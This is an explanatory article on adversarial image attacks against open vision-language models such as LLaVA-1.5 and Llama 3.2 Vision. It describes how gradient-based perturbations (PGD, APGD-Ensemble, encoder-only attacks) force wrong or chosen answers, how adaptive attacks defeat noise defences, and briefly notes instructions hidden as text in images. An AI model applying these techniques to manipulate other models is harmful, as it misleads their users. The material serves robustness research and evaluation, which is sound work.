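# Adversarial robustness of open vision-language models: image attacks on LLaVA, Llama 3.2 Vision and other architectures

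## How open vision-language models read an image, and how an image attack works

A vision-language model is a language model that also takes images as input and answers in text. For example, a user uploads a photograph of a field and types "How many sheep are there?", and the model writes "Two". The developer of an open model publishes its weights, the billions of numbers set during training, so anyone can download and run it. Anyone can also compute how much changing each pixel would shift the answer, and in which direction, which makes open models convenient to attack. An attacker can use this information to change the photograph by amounts too small to notice and turn "Two" into "None" or another answer chosen in advance. A model's adversarial robustness is the degree to which its answers stay the same despite this kind of tampering.

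Researchers first studied the problem in image classifiers, networks that give each picture one label from a fixed list. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) gave it a mathematical form that attacks on vision-language models still use nearly unchanged. These models produce free text instead of a label, so an attack can have more kinds of results. *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (Malik, Naseer and Khan, 2026) lists invented objects, answers that break the developer's policies, and fluent, plausible answers that say what the attacker wants. Open models also differ a good deal in architecture, and some designs may be harder to attack than others.

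### One image and one question through LLaVA-1.5

In *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2023) built LLaVA-1.5 by joining an existing vision encoder to an existing language model with a small connector. It makes a good first example because its design is about the simplest there is.

The software resizes the sheep photograph to 336 × 336 pixels. Each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value, for a total of 338,688 numbers. These go into the vision encoder, the network that turns an image into a list of feature vectors. LLaVA-1.5 uses CLIP ViT-L/14, where "ViT" stands for vision transformer and "14" is the patch size in pixels. The encoder cuts the image into 24 × 24 = 576 patches of 14 × 14 pixels and turns each patch into a vector. The vectors then pass through 24 layers (*From One-to-One to Many-to-Many*, 2026), and in every layer each vector takes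 in information from all the others. A change to one pixel in the corner can therefore in principle alter the features of every patch.

CLIP's image encoder outputs 576 vectors of 1,024 numbers each. OpenAI trained CLIP on 400 million captioned images from the internet to place each image close to its own caption and far from the others. The vectors therefore encode the kinds of things captions mention, such as sheep and grass.

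The language model can't use these vectors yet, because its own vectors for words have a different length and a different meaning. The connector translates. In the original LLaVA of April 2023 it was a single matrix $W$, and *Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023) writes the whole step as

$$H_v = W \cdot Z_v, \quad Z_v = g(X_v),$$

where $X_v$ is the image, $g$ the encoder and $H_v$ the list of translated vectors. LLaVA-1.5 replaces the matrix with two layers and a simple nonlinear function between them. In the sizes that *X-LLaVA* (2024) lists, a 576 × 1,024 block of features goes in and a 576 × 5,120 block comes out. Nothing gets dropped or merged on the way: 576 patches remain 576 vectors.

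The software splits the question into tokens (words or pieces of words) and looks up a vector for each. It then joins the image and question vectors into one sequence and feeds them to the language backbone. In LLaVA-1.5 this is Vicuna, a chat model fine-tuned from Meta's Llama 2, as *Comparison Visual Instruction Tuning* (2024) notes. Vicuna processes the image vectors in the same layers as the words. It computes a probability for every possible next token, emits one, adds it to the sequence and repeats until the answer is complete. Liu and colleagues also trained the model to answer with a single word or phrase when the question ends by requesting one. This matters because many robustness tests score short answers against a list.

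Training took two stages. First the connector alone learned from 558,000 image-caption pairs, then the connector and Vicuna learned together from 665,000 examples of instructions with answers. *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026) attributes most of LLaVA's abilities to the second stage and little to the architecture. The encoder stayed frozen throughout, which matters to an attacker because its weights are exactly those of a public network that anyone could download before LLaVA existed.

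### Other ways of connecting the parts

*BLIP-2* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2023) uses a much narrower connector between image and text. This query transformer, or Q-Former, is a small transformer with 188 million parameters, including 32 learned vectors called queries. The queries exchange information with each other and draw on the image features, and the Q-Former passes on only their final states. With CLIP ViT-L/14 as the encoder, it takes in 257 vectors of 1,024 numbers (256 patches and one summary vector) and outputs 32 vectors of 768 numbers, less than a tenth as many numbers. A linear layer converts these to the length the language model needs, and the model places them before the text. Li and colleagues trained only the Q-Former and this layer, and kept both the encoder (CLIP or the larger EVA-CLIP ViT-g/14) and the language model (OPT or FlanT5) frozen.

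The BLIP-2 paper calls the Q-Former an "information bottleneck" that removes irrelevant visual information. It does not necessarily remove adversarial noise, because it learned what to discard from ordinary images, and an attacker with the weights can search for changes that it does not discard.

InstructBLIP has the same kind of encoder and Q-Former as BLIP-2, but uses Vicuna as its language model. Its Q-Former also takes the user's instruction as input, so the question influences which visual information reaches Vicuna. Instruction training changed only the Q-Former. Cui, Aparcedo and colleagues (2023) chose LLaVA-1.5, BLIP-2 and InstructBLIP for *On the Robustness of Large Multimodal Models Against Image Adversarial Attacks*, partly because LLaVA-1.5 and InstructBLIP share a language model, while BLIP-2 and InstructBLIP share an encoder and a connector design. This makes InstructBLIP useful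 to compare with LLaVA-1.5, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the connector because their encoders also differ.

Another family of models uses cross-attention, which keeps the image vectors out of the sequence of text tokens. Extra layers inside the language model compare each text token with all the image vectors and add a weighted mixture of them to the token's own vector. The image vectors supply the keys for the comparison and the values for the mixture. DeepMind's closed model Flamingo worked this way. *OpenFlamingo* (Gao, Awadalla and colleagues, 2023) describes an open copy of the same name, which takes features from a frozen CLIP ViT-L/14 and passes them through a Perceiver resampler, a module that maps a grid of variable size to "a *fixed* number of output tokens" (*Flamingo*, 2022). Cross-attention modules then feed the result into a frozen language model at every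 layer, every second layer or every fourth layer, depending on the version.

Llama 3.2 Vision also belongs to this family. According to its model card, Meta's *Llama 3.2 11B Vision*, it combines the text model Llama 3.1 with a separately trained adapter of cross-attention layers, and was released on 25 September 2024 in sizes of 11 and 90 billion parameters. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) gives more detail, but describes the vision module as it was two months before the release. The encoder is a ViT-H/14, and *VLMs Can Aggregate Scattered Training Patches* (2025) names the same encoder for the released model. Meta added eight layers to it, which increased its size from 630 million to 850 million parameters. For each patch, the encoder outputs 7,680 numbers, which combine the features of its last layer with those of five earlier ones, because the final features of such an encoder lose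 fine detail about where things are. A cross-attention layer follows every fourth layer of the language model. Meta froze the language model to preserve its behaviour on text and continued training the encoder, the reverse of how LLaVA-1.5 was trained.

LLaVA-1.5 and Llama 3.2 Vision differ in the encoder, the connector and which parts the developers trained. If one of them resists attacks better, the comparison alone can't show that cross-attention is the reason. There is also no obvious reason to expect cross-attention to protect a model. Meta's engineers ran into numerical problems when they trained with low-precision arithmetic. They say the most likely explanation is that image vectors enter the language model at every cross-attention layer, so small errors in the vectors compound. Rounding errors are not attacks, but both reach the language model through these layers.

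Llama 4 goes further in merging the two kinds of input. Meta's *The Llama 4 herd* (2025) describes "early fusion", in which text and image tokens run through one backbone that learned from text, images and video together instead of having vision added afterwards. Llama 4 still has a vision encoder, based on Meta's version of CLIP, MetaCLIP. Meta trained this encoder separately alongside a frozen Llama model.

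| Model | Vision encoder | Connector | Where the image enters | Language backbone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 (2023) | CLIP ViT-L/14, frozen | two-layer projection | 576 vectors in the prompt | Vicuna, trained further |
| BLIP-2 (2023) | CLIP ViT-L/14 or EVA-CLIP ViT-g/14, frozen | Q-Former and linear layer | 32 vectors before the text | OPT or FlanT5, frozen |
| InstructBLIP (2023) | EVA-CLIP, frozen | Q-Former that also takes the instruction | vectors before the text | Vicuna, frozen |
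| OpenFlamingo (2023) | CLIP ViT-L/14, frozen | Perceiver resampler and cross-attention | every layer, or every second or fourth | MPT or RedPajama, frozen |
| Llama 3.2 Vision (2024) | ViT-H/14, trained further | cross-attention | after every fourth layer | Llama 3.1, frozen |
| Llama 4 (2025) | based on MetaCLIP, trained further | early fusion | in one sequence with the text | Llama 4, trained on text and images together |

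### The perturbation and what it is for

In all six designs, an unbroken chain of calculations leads from the pixel values to the probability of each word in the answer. Each step is smooth enough for backpropagation, the standard algorithm for training networks, to run through the chain in reverse and compute a gradient. For each of the 338,688 numbers in the image, the gradient gives how much the output would change if that number rose slightly. Training uses gradients to adjust the weights, but an attack keeps the weights fixed and uses gradients to adjust the image. Text is harder to adjust this way because a word can only be replaced with another word, whereas a pixel can be made slightly brighter.

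Write $x$ for the image, with every channel value scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and $\delta$ for what the attacker adds to it. The perturbation budget ε is the most that any single channel value may change:

$$\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon.$$

Image files store channel values as whole numbers from 0 to 255, so researchers write ε as a fraction of 255. At ε = 8/255, a value of 120 may end up anywhere from 112 to 128. The budget limits the size of each change but not the number of changes, so an attack can alter every pixel at once. Cui and colleagues found perturbations of 8/255 almost imperceptible and perturbations of 51/255 (0.2) obvious. Malik and colleagues use 4/255 and 8/255 in their evaluations.

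A cap on how much each channel can change is a rough stand-in for whether the image looks the same to a person. Mądry and colleagues adopted it as a natural starting point and called for better measures of similarity. Some attacks already use a different measure. The Carlini-Wagner attack (CW), which Cui and colleagues also ran, keeps the overall Euclidean size of the change small without setting a cap per pixel, so its settings and an ε can't be converted into each other.

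The attacker also needs a number to push up or down. For a model with weights $\theta$, an image $x$, a prompt $p$ and an answer $y$ of $T$ tokens, that number is the same loss that developers use in training:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta; x, p, y) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log P_\theta(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x, p).$$

The loss is small when the model gives the answer $y$ a high probability. Suppose "Two" is a single token with probability 0.9. The loss is then −ln 0.9, about 0.1. If an attack lowers the probability to 0.05, the loss rises to about 3.

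An untargeted attack wants the right answer gone and doesn't care what replaces it. It maximises the loss of the correct answer $y$:

$$\delta^* = \arg\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \mathcal{L}(\theta; x+\delta, p, y).$$

A targeted attack wants one particular answer $y^{\text{tgt}}$, say "None", and minimises the loss of that:

$$\delta^* = \arg\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \mathcal{L}(\theta; x+\delta, p, y^{\text{tgt}}).$$

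On the sheep question, the untargeted attack succeeds if the model answers "Three", "None" or with a sentence about a bicycle, while the targeted attack succeeds only if it answers "None". Success rates for the two goals therefore aren't directly comparable. Both rates are also hard to interpret without knowing how often the same model errs on the unaltered image and how often it answers correctly with no image.

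### One step of projected gradient descent

The simplest way to use the gradient is to take a single step. The fast gradient sign method computes the gradient once and moves every channel value by the full ε in whichever direction raises the loss. Projected gradient descent, or PGD, takes many smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each one:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+\mathcal{S}}\left(x^t + \alpha \, \mathrm{sgn}\left(\nabla_x \mathcal{L}(\theta; x^t, p, y)\right)\right).$$

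Here $x^t$ is the image after $t$ steps, $\alpha$ is the step size, and sgn keeps only the sign of the gradient. The projection $\Pi$ moves any value outside the allowed range back to the nearest allowed value. For a targeted attack, the plus sign becomes a minus and $y^{\text{tgt}}$ replaces $y$.

With the settings of Cui and colleagues, ε = 8/255 and α = 2/255, a pixel might start at red 200, green 100 and blue 254. Partway through an untargeted attack, it might be at 208, 98 and 255, with a gradient of +0.002, −0.0004 and +0.01 for the three channels.

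Red has a positive gradient, so it moves from 208 to 210. The budget allows only 192 to 208, so the projection returns it to 208. Green has a negative gradient and moves from 98 to 96, where it stays because its range is 92 to 108. Blue would move from 255 to 257, which the budget permits, but an image file cannot hold a value above 255, so blue remains at 255. The pixel after the step is (208, 96, 255). Before these limits were applied, the step was exactly 2 for every channel regardless of the size of its gradient, even though blue's gradient was 25 times as large as green's.

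The attack updates all the other pixels in the same way during the same step. Cui and colleagues ran 20 steps, enough to move a channel value 40 levels in total. With a budget of 8, the value can reach its limit in four steps, and the remaining steps let it reverse direction if the gradient changes sign.

In 2017, Mądry and colleagues tested how well PGD finds the worst image within the budget by restarting it from 100,000 random points around each of several test images. The final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers, and they conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better. But they tested small classifiers of handwritten digits and thumbnail photographs, and the result may not carry over to a model with billions of parameters that writes sentences. A stronger attack may succeed where PGD fails, so later studies add versions with automatic step sizes and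 sequences of several attacks, such as APGD-Ensemble. Mądry and colleagues also used PGD for defence by training a network on images that PGD had just altered, a procedure that produces robust encoders.

### What the attacker has access to

Everything so far assumes a white-box attack, which the attacker computes using the target model's own weights and gradients. This assumption normally holds for open models, because attackers can download the weights, but it would be a strong assumption for a closed commercial model.

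In a transfer attack, the attacker computes the perturbation on one model and tries it on another, hoping that both make the same mistake. This is the realistic option when the target's weights are secret, but it usually succeeds less often than attacking the target directly. Mądry and colleagues found that their best classifiers were considerably more robust to transferred images than to direct attacks.

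Some attacks fall between white-box and black-box. Cui and colleagues computed all their perturbations on the vision encoder alone, which saves a great deal of computation because the language model never runs during the attack. They call these attacks white-box, which is true for CLIP, but the attacks used no information about what Vicuna would do with the altered features. Papers also define "black-box" differently. Cui and colleagues use it for an attacker who gets only outputs such as labels or scores. Malik and colleagues use it for an attacker who has the architecture, weights and gradients and lacks only knowledge of the random transformations that a defender applies to the image before the model processes it. An attack success rate under the second definition is weak evidence of how safe a model is against an attacker who gets only outputs.

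One popular way to mislead a vision-language model is to put readable text in the image, such as a sign that says "there are no sheep here" or an instruction to the model. This isn't a perturbation in the above sense, because it requires no gradient, isn't bounded by ε, and is visible to a person looking at the picture. It exploits the model's ability to read text, which developers train deliberately. Meta, for instance, trained Llama 3's vision module on questions and tables that it had rendered as images. Whether a model should believe or obey text in a picture is a separate security question, and success rates for such images don't belong in a comparison of perturbations under a fixed budget.

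### Which models the evidence comes from

Most attack studies of open models use systems that are old by the standards of late 2026. Meta's download page, *Llama 4 models*, still listed Llama 4, which dates from April 2025, as the latest Llama in August 2026. Other open model families use newer components. Among the models in *Diagnosing Bottlenecks in Data Visualization Understanding by Vision-Language Models* (2025), LLaVA-OneVision combines the SigLIP encoder with a Qwen2 language model, and InternVL3 has its own encoder, InternViT. Both still pass the image to the language model as extra tokens in the prompt, as LLaVA did in 2023.

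LLaVA-1.5 nevertheless remains the standard test subject. Malik and colleagues built on its 7-billion-parameter version in June 2026. In *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models*, Fox, Buchanan and Papadopoulos (2025) attacked the 13-billion version and a Llama 3.2 Vision model that they label "8B-2". Meta's model card lists no such size, so this is presumably the 11-billion model, whose language part has 8 billion parameters. LLaVA-1.5 is still a reasonable choice because its weights and training data are public, it fits on modest hardware, and new results can be compared with earlier ones. However, much of what follows concerns a frozen CLIP encoder from 2021 that newer models have replaced or retrained.

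## Measuring attack success against clean-image and no-image baselines

Many tests of image attacks use VQAv2, a set of questions about photographs with ten human answers to each question. Its official score gives partial credit. If $a$ is the model's answer and $a_1, \dots, a_{10}$ are the human answers, *Show, Ask, Attend, and Answer* (2017) writes the score as

$$\mathrm{Acc}(a) = \frac{1}{10} \sum_{k=1}^{10} \min\left(\frac{\sum_{j \ne k} \mathbb{1}(a = a_j)}{3},\, 1\right).$$

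The VQA accuracy formula leaves out one of the ten people who answered the question, counts how many of the other nine gave the model's answer, and gives a third of a point per match, up to one point. It repeats this for each person and averages the results. An answer that only one person gave scores 0.3, one that two people gave scores 0.6, one that three gave scores 0.9, and one that four or more gave scores 1. A VQA accuracy of 75% therefore doesn't mean that 75% of the answers were right, and counting "correct" answers requires choosing a cut-off score.

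### Four measures that can disagree

Let $c$ be a model's accuracy on clean images and $r$ its accuracy on the same questions after an attack. Papers report $r$, the absolute drop $c - r$, or the relative drop $(c - r)/c$. Some instead report an attack success rate, which is the share of initially correct answers that the attack makes wrong.

The two models in this table are invented. Each answers the same 1,000 questions, with every answer simply right or wrong.

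| | Invented model A | Invented model B |
|---|---|---|
| Right on clean images | 800 | 500 |
| Right under attack | 400 | 200 |
| Right under attack but wrong on the clean image | 20 | 10 |
| Accuracy under attack | 40% | 20% |
| Absolute drop | 40 points | 30 points |
| Relative drop | 50% | 60% |
| Attack success rate | 420 of 800, or 52.5% | 310 of 500, or 62% |

B looks more robust by absolute drop, but it had fewer points to lose, and A looks more robust by the other three measures. Differences in clean accuracy also complicate real comparisons. Fox and colleagues found a smaller drop for Llama 3.2 Vision than for LLaVA, but Llama also had the lower clean accuracy in their setup.

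The attack success rate is slightly higher than the relative drop because a perturbation occasionally turns a wrong answer into a right one. These cases raise accuracy under attack but don't count toward the success rate. If there are $G$ such cases and the model answered $C$ questions correctly before the attack, the success rate equals the relative drop plus $G/C$. For model A, that is 50% plus 20/800, or 52.5%.

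No single measure is enough, because a useless program can be perfectly robust. According to *Making the V in VQA Matter* (2016), which introduced the VQAv2 dataset, a program that answers "yes" to every question scores 25.98% on the test set. No image attack can lower that score, so the drop and the attack success rate are both zero. Papers should report at least $c$ and $r$, from which a reader can calculate both drops.

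Success also depends on what the attacker set out to do. In *Mind the Spike*, Ngnawé, Pequignot and colleagues (2026) attacked the extremely large internal values, or spikes, that some vision-language models produce for a few image tokens. Changes of only 1/255 were enough to create or remove spikes in nine of the ten models that have them. Yet the models gave the same yes/no answers in 93 to 100% of attempts, so an attack that met its goal would barely change VQA accuracy.

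### How much a model can answer without the image

The clean-image baseline keeps a model's ordinary errors from being counted as attack successes. In tests by Malik and colleagues, LLaVA-1.5-7B scored 75.46 on clean VQAv2 images, so it missed about a quarter of the available points without an attack. Ideally, the clean and attacked scores come from the same questions. *Robust CLIP* (Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues, 2024) used all available samples for clean scores but 500 random images for attacked ones, which adds a little sampling error to every drop in score computed from its results.

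The clean-image baseline doesn't show how much of the score depends on the image. *A survey on VQA_Datasets and Approaches* (2021) notes that "2" was the right answer to 39% of the questions beginning "How many" in the first VQA dataset. A model would have had a fair chance of answering "Two" without seeing the sheep photograph. To reduce such guessing, VQAv2 pairs each question with two similar images that have different answers.

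*Making the V in VQA Matter* tested a model that received the question but no image. After training on VQAv2 questions and answers, it scored 44.26% on the test set, with 67.01% on yes/no questions, 31.55% on number questions and 27.37% on all others.

Set beside that figure, LLaVA's 75.46 looks different. If LLaVA could guess equally well, the image would contribute only about 31 points, and an attack that merely made the picture unreadable would cut the score to around 44. Anything much lower would mean that the attack pushes the model towards wrong answers instead of just depriving it of information. The comparison is rough because the question-only model was a much older system that the researchers trained for the purpose. A careful study would measure LLaVA's own no-image accuracy, $b$, and report the fraction of the image's contribution that survives the attack:

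$$\frac{r - b}{c - b}.$$

Subtracting the no-image score can reverse the ranking of the invented models again. Suppose A scores 40% without images and B scores 10%. Under attack, A keeps (40 − 40)/(80 − 40) = 0% of its gain from images, while B keeps (20 − 10)/(50 − 10) = 25%.

In practice, $b$ varies widely with the model and with how the researcher removes the image. *The Art of SOCRATIC QUESTIONING* (2023) reports no-image accuracies on VQAv2 of 35.88% for GPT-3, a text-only model, and 1.46% for BLIP-2. The paper suggests that test questions may have leaked into the training data. Guessing from the question alone could explain GPT-3's score just as well, since the question-only model of 2016 scored higher. BLIP-2 apparently received a black rectangle instead of the photograph, and its answers may have described the rectangle.

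Testing without an image can underestimate how much the language backbone can guess. *Bridging the Missing-Modality Gap* (2026) gave LLaVA and its backbone Vicuna the same text-only exam questions, and LLaVA did consistently worse. Another option is to supply a photograph from a different question, which keeps the input normal but may suggest a specific wrong answer. It seems best to report more than one of these baselines.

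The no-image baseline also depends on the benchmark. Six open models, including Llama 3.2 11B Vision, scored between 5.2% and 8.7% without images on the base questions of *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (2026), so guessing is hardly a concern there. In *MIRAGE* (2026), by contrast, no-image accuracy $b$ was more than half of the accuracy with images $c$ for every frontier model on every benchmark it was tested on.

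No-image baselines depend on how responses are counted. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) tested five models on 4,751 questions without the images, and for 46.1% of the questions at least one model answered correctly. Because this figure pools five models, it is only an upper bound on any one model's accuracy. GPT-5.5 returned an empty response to 78.9% of the questions without an image. Counting those responses as wrong makes the model look bad at guessing, when it may not have guessed.

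### Random noise of the same size

An attack slightly damages the image, and damage alone can cause mistakes. The control changes every channel value by the same ε as the attack, but up or down at random. If this noise lowers accuracy as much as the attack does, the optimisation was no more effective than random noise.

In theory, an attack that follows the signs of the gradients raises the loss far more than random-sign noise of the same size. For small changes, the effect on the loss is approximately the sum, over all channel values, of each change times its gradient. If $g$ is the list of gradients and each value changes by $\varepsilon$, following the signs makes every term positive and raises the loss by $\varepsilon \|g\|_1$, where $\|g\|_1$ is the sum of the gradients' absolute values. With random signs the terms mostly cancel, leaving a typical change of $\varepsilon \|g\|_2$, where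 $\|g\|_2$ is the square root of the sum of squares. For an image of 338,688 channel values with gradients of equal size, the first is √338,688, or about 580, times the second. Real gradients are unequal and the approximation breaks down over larger steps, so the true ratio is smaller.

In experiments, LLaVA tolerates noise fairly well. *Demystifying the Visual Quality Paradox in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) lists seven benchmark scores for LLaVA-1.5-7B with and without Gaussian noise. With noise, three scores rose, four fell, and none changed by more than about 5% of its original value. Malik and colleagues likewise found that noise left performance on clean images largely intact.

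Stronger noise can still cause errors, as *Safeguarding Vision-Language Models* (2025) shows for LLaVA-1.5, MiniGPT-4 and InternVL2 using Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a typical change is about 25 levels out of 255, three times the maximum at ε = 8/255. Those errors therefore can't explain the effect of an 8/255 attack, which needs noise of matching size as its control.

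Harmless edits offer a further check. *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* measured its 8/255 perturbations with LPIPS, an estimate of how different two images look, on which 0 means identical. The average was 0.067. Cropping two pixels and resizing the image gave 0.074, and a nearly lossless JPEG copy gave 0.006. If a model changes its answer after the attack but not after the crop, visible damage is an unlikely explanation. (For attacks that steer the style or content of answers, researchers need one more control: simply asking for the same behaviour in text.)

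### Why the strength of the attack decides the result

Malik and colleagues attacked LLaVA-1.5-7B with the standard CLIP encoder in two ways and got very different scores on VQAv2.

| Images | VQAv2 accuracy |
|---|---|
| Clean | 75.46 |
| APGD, ε = 4/255 | 28.40 |
| APGD, ε = 8/255 | 26.34 |
| APGD-Ensemble, ε = 8/255 | 0 |

Doubling the budget removed two points, and changing the attack removed the remaining 26. Someone who had run only APGD could have concluded that LLaVA withstands much of the attack, but APGD had missed perturbations that would have worked.

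APGD, the version of PGD with automatic step sizes, ran for 100 steps here to make one human answer unlikely, but the model can still score by giving another accepted answer. If six people called the animals in a photograph "sheep" and four called them "lambs", an attack on "sheep" may leave the model answering "lambs", which still earns a full point under the official scoring.

APGD-Ensemble closes this gap with several attempts on each image. Schlarmann and colleagues, whose pipeline Malik and colleagues followed, describe the steps for VQA:

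1. Run APGD for 100 steps against each of the five most frequent human answers, using cheap low-precision arithmetic. As soon as a question's score reaches zero, stop attacking it.
2. Take the questions that still score points and attack them at higher precision. Use the human answer that brought the lowest score so far, and start from the perturbation already found.
3. If that fails, run targeted attacks towards "Maybe" and then "Word".

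The last step pushes the model towards "Word", an answer almost nobody gives to a question about a photograph. This also pushes the model away from "sheep" and "lambs".

A score of 0 is a worst case over many attempts, because the attacker knows the right answers and keeps searching until the model gives something else. It doesn't estimate how LLaVA would do on an image that someone tampered with once. It also doesn't mean that the model can't see the image. A model that couldn't see it would still guess some answers correctly, and even always answering "yes" gets 26%.

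An attack that makes more attempts need not take longer. Schlarmann and colleagues compared their ensemble with an earlier single attack that used the higher precision throughout, on 200 samples each from VQAv2 and the captioning dataset COCO. The ensemble averaged 40 minutes and the earlier attack more than five hours, because the ensemble's fast, lower-precision first stage handled the easy images. Against OpenFlamingo-9B at 4/255, the ensemble lowered VQAv2 accuracy to 4.1, compared with 6.5 for the single attack. The gap was wider when a robust encoder replaced CLIP, with accuracy at 21.4 under the ensemble and 29.8 under the single attack. A weak attack can therefore overstate the robustness of a defended model more than that of an undefended one.

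Attack success also depends on the number of steps. In a targeted attack on LLaVA-1.5-7B at 2/255, Schlarmann and colleagues got the exact target sentence in 59.3% of attempts after 500 steps and in every attempt after 10,000. At 4/255, 500 steps were enough to get it in every attempt.

### Gradient masking, low precision and adaptive attacks

Gradient attacks rely on the gradient to guide them toward a damaging perturbation. Gradient masking occurs when the gradient fails to do this even though such a perturbation exists within the budget. The model then looks robust because the attack doesn't find the perturbation.

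Rounding can cause this. Half precision stores each number in 16 bits and keeps about three significant digits, while single precision uses 32 bits and keeps about seven. The smallest positive number in half precision is about 0.00000006, so a gradient of 0.00000002 rounds to zero. PGD uses only the sign of the gradient, so it can still change a pixel whose gradient is tiny, but not one whose gradient is zero. Very confident answers can also produce zero gradients, because half precision rounds a probability of 0.9999 to 1, which makes both the loss and its gradient exactly zero.

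APGD-Ensemble changes the precision, the number of answers and the number of attempts together, so its results don't show how much of LLaVA's 26 points came from rounding. The single attack did miss stronger perturbations, though. On TextVQA, a set of questions about text in images, Malik and colleagues report a score of 6.2 under APGD at 4/255 and 6.52 at 8/255. Every perturbation allowed at 4/255 is also allowed at 8/255, so a perfect attack would never leave a higher score with the larger budget. Other signs of a weak attack are that random noise works as well, or that images from another model work better than a direct white-box attack.

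Defences can also mask gradients, sometimes by accident. If the defender adds fresh random noise to every image, the attacker computes the gradient for one draw of the noise, but the model then receives another. Malik and colleagues tested a noise defence with an adaptive attack, which takes the defence into account. The attack averages the loss over many noisy copies of the image, so the perturbation has to work for most of them. LLaVA with standard CLIP still recovered from near zero to scores comparable with those of robust models. However, they state that this protection does not extend to fully white-box adaptive attackers. The result is evidence that noise hinders some attackers, but it does not measure the model's worst-case performance.

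### Sampling error with 500 images

Strong attacks are expensive, so both Malik and colleagues and Schlarmann and colleagues ran theirs on 500 random images per dataset. For $n$ questions and an accuracy $p$, the standard error is at most about

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

With $p = 0.7546$ and $n = 500$, the standard error is 1.9 points, so the 95% interval is roughly 75.5 ± 3.8. The interval is widest at an accuracy of 50%, where it reaches ± 4.4. Partial credit makes the true error a little smaller. The fall from 75.46 to 26.34 is far larger than this margin of error, but the two-point difference between 28.40 and 26.34 is within it.

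When two models are tested on separate samples, the uncertainty in the difference between their accuracies can exceed six percentage points. Testing them on the same questions usually reduces it, because only the questions that one model gets right and the other gets wrong affect the comparison. Suppose that, under attack, there are 30 such questions out of 500 that only the first model gets right and 20 that only the second does. The difference is 2 points, with a 95% interval of about ± 2.8, so even testing on the same questions doesn't establish which model is better in this case.

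Attack success rates have a smaller denominator because they count only questions the model first answered correctly. With 500 questions, invented model B would have only 250 correct answers to attack, and its 62% would have an uncertainty of ± 6 points. Extreme results need a different calculation. If an attack never succeeds in $n$ independent attempts, the true rate could still be as high as about $3/n$. Malik and colleagues ran their targeted attacks on 25 images with three target captions each. If none of those 75 attempts succeeded, the true rate could still be 4%, and probably higher, since attempts on the same image aren't independent.

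### CIDEr, the score for captions

When the model describes an image instead of answering a question, there is no short answer to check. Researchers usually report CIDEr, which compares the model's caption with several human captions, five per image in COCO and Flickr30k. It splits each caption into phrases of $n$ consecutive words and gives every phrase a weight, higher if the phrase is frequent in that caption and lower if it is common across the dataset. "A sheep" counts for more than "on a". With $g^n$ for the resulting list of weights, $q$ for the model's caption and $s_1, \dots, s_m$ for the human ones,

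$$\mathrm{CIDEr}_n(q) = \frac{1}{m} \sum_{j=1}^{m} \frac{g^n(q) \cdot g^n(s_j)}{\|g^n(q)\| \, \|g^n(s_j)\|}.$$

Each term is 1 if the two captions have the same weighted phrases in the same proportions, and 0 if they share none. The final score averages over phrases of one to four words. The usual version, CIDEr-D, also penalises differences in length and multiplies the score by ten, and papers then multiply it by 100. With this scaling, LLaVA can score 121.30 on clean COCO images. Because the score is not a percentage, averaging it with VQA accuracies, as Schlarmann and colleagues do in a summary column, gives a number with no clear meaning.

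In tests by Malik and colleagues, the COCO score falls from 121.30 to 6.34 under APGD and to 1.63 under APGD-Ensemble, both at 8/255. Both attacked scores are so low that the difference between them reveals little about robustness. The pipeline that Schlarmann and colleagues describe stops attacking a COCO image once its score is below 10, so the remaining score depends partly on that stopping rule.

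CIDEr scores a caption by the wording it shares with reference captions, not by its accuracy. "Two horses standing in a field" shares most of its wording with "two sheep standing in a field" and may score well despite the wrong animal, while an accurate caption in unusual words scores badly. The score can therefore drop only slightly when an attack changes one important fact. For targeted attacks, Schlarmann and colleagues also check whether the output contains the attacker's exact sentence, which gives a success rate that doesn't depend on judging similarity.

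## The vision encoder as the point of attack

Because LLaVA-1.5 uses the public CLIP encoder unchanged, an attacker can compute a perturbation on CLIP alone. Such an attack has no question to work from and no answer to make less likely, so it needs something else to push. Mei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *VEAttack*, push the features of the perturbed image away from those of the original:

$$\delta^* = \arg\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \cos\left(E(x+\delta),\, E(x)\right),$$

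where $E(x)$ stands for the encoder's patch vectors. The cosine is 1 when the old and new features point in the same direction, and it falls as they diverge. PGD minimises it in the same way as any other loss.

### How damage in the encoder reaches the answer

Everything the language model learns about the picture comes from the encoder by way of the connector, so the attack works unless one of them removes the damage. For the single-matrix connector of the original LLaVA, Mei and colleagues prove that the connector can't remove it. If the attack shifts the features by $\Delta Z$, then

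$$\|W \Delta Z\|_F \ge \sigma_{\min}(W)\, \|\Delta Z\|_F.$$

Here $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the Euclidean size of the shift, and $\sigma_{\min}(W)$ is the factor by which $W$ scales the direction it shrinks most. Mei and colleagues measured this factor as about 0.597 in LLaVA-1.5-7B, so a shift of size 10 would reach the language model with a size of at least about 6. The connector turns 1,024 numbers per patch into 4,096, which leaves room to preserve every direction. The proof doesn't strictly cover LLaVA-1.5, whose connector has two layers with a nonlinear function between them. It also covers only the language model's input, so Vicuna could in principle receive shifted features and still give the same answer.

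The effect of an attack depends heavily on which of the encoder's outputs it changes. Besides the patch vectors, CLIP's transformer produces a class token, a vector that summarises the image and that CLIP compares with captions. LLaVA ignores the class token and uses the patch vectors, so an attack on the class token harms LLaVA only indirectly, by shifting the patch vectors. Mei and colleagues estimate that the patch vectors shift by at most about $3/\sqrt{n}$ as much as the class token, where $n$ is the number of patches. This is 19% for 256 patches, but they assume that attention is spread almost evenly over the image.

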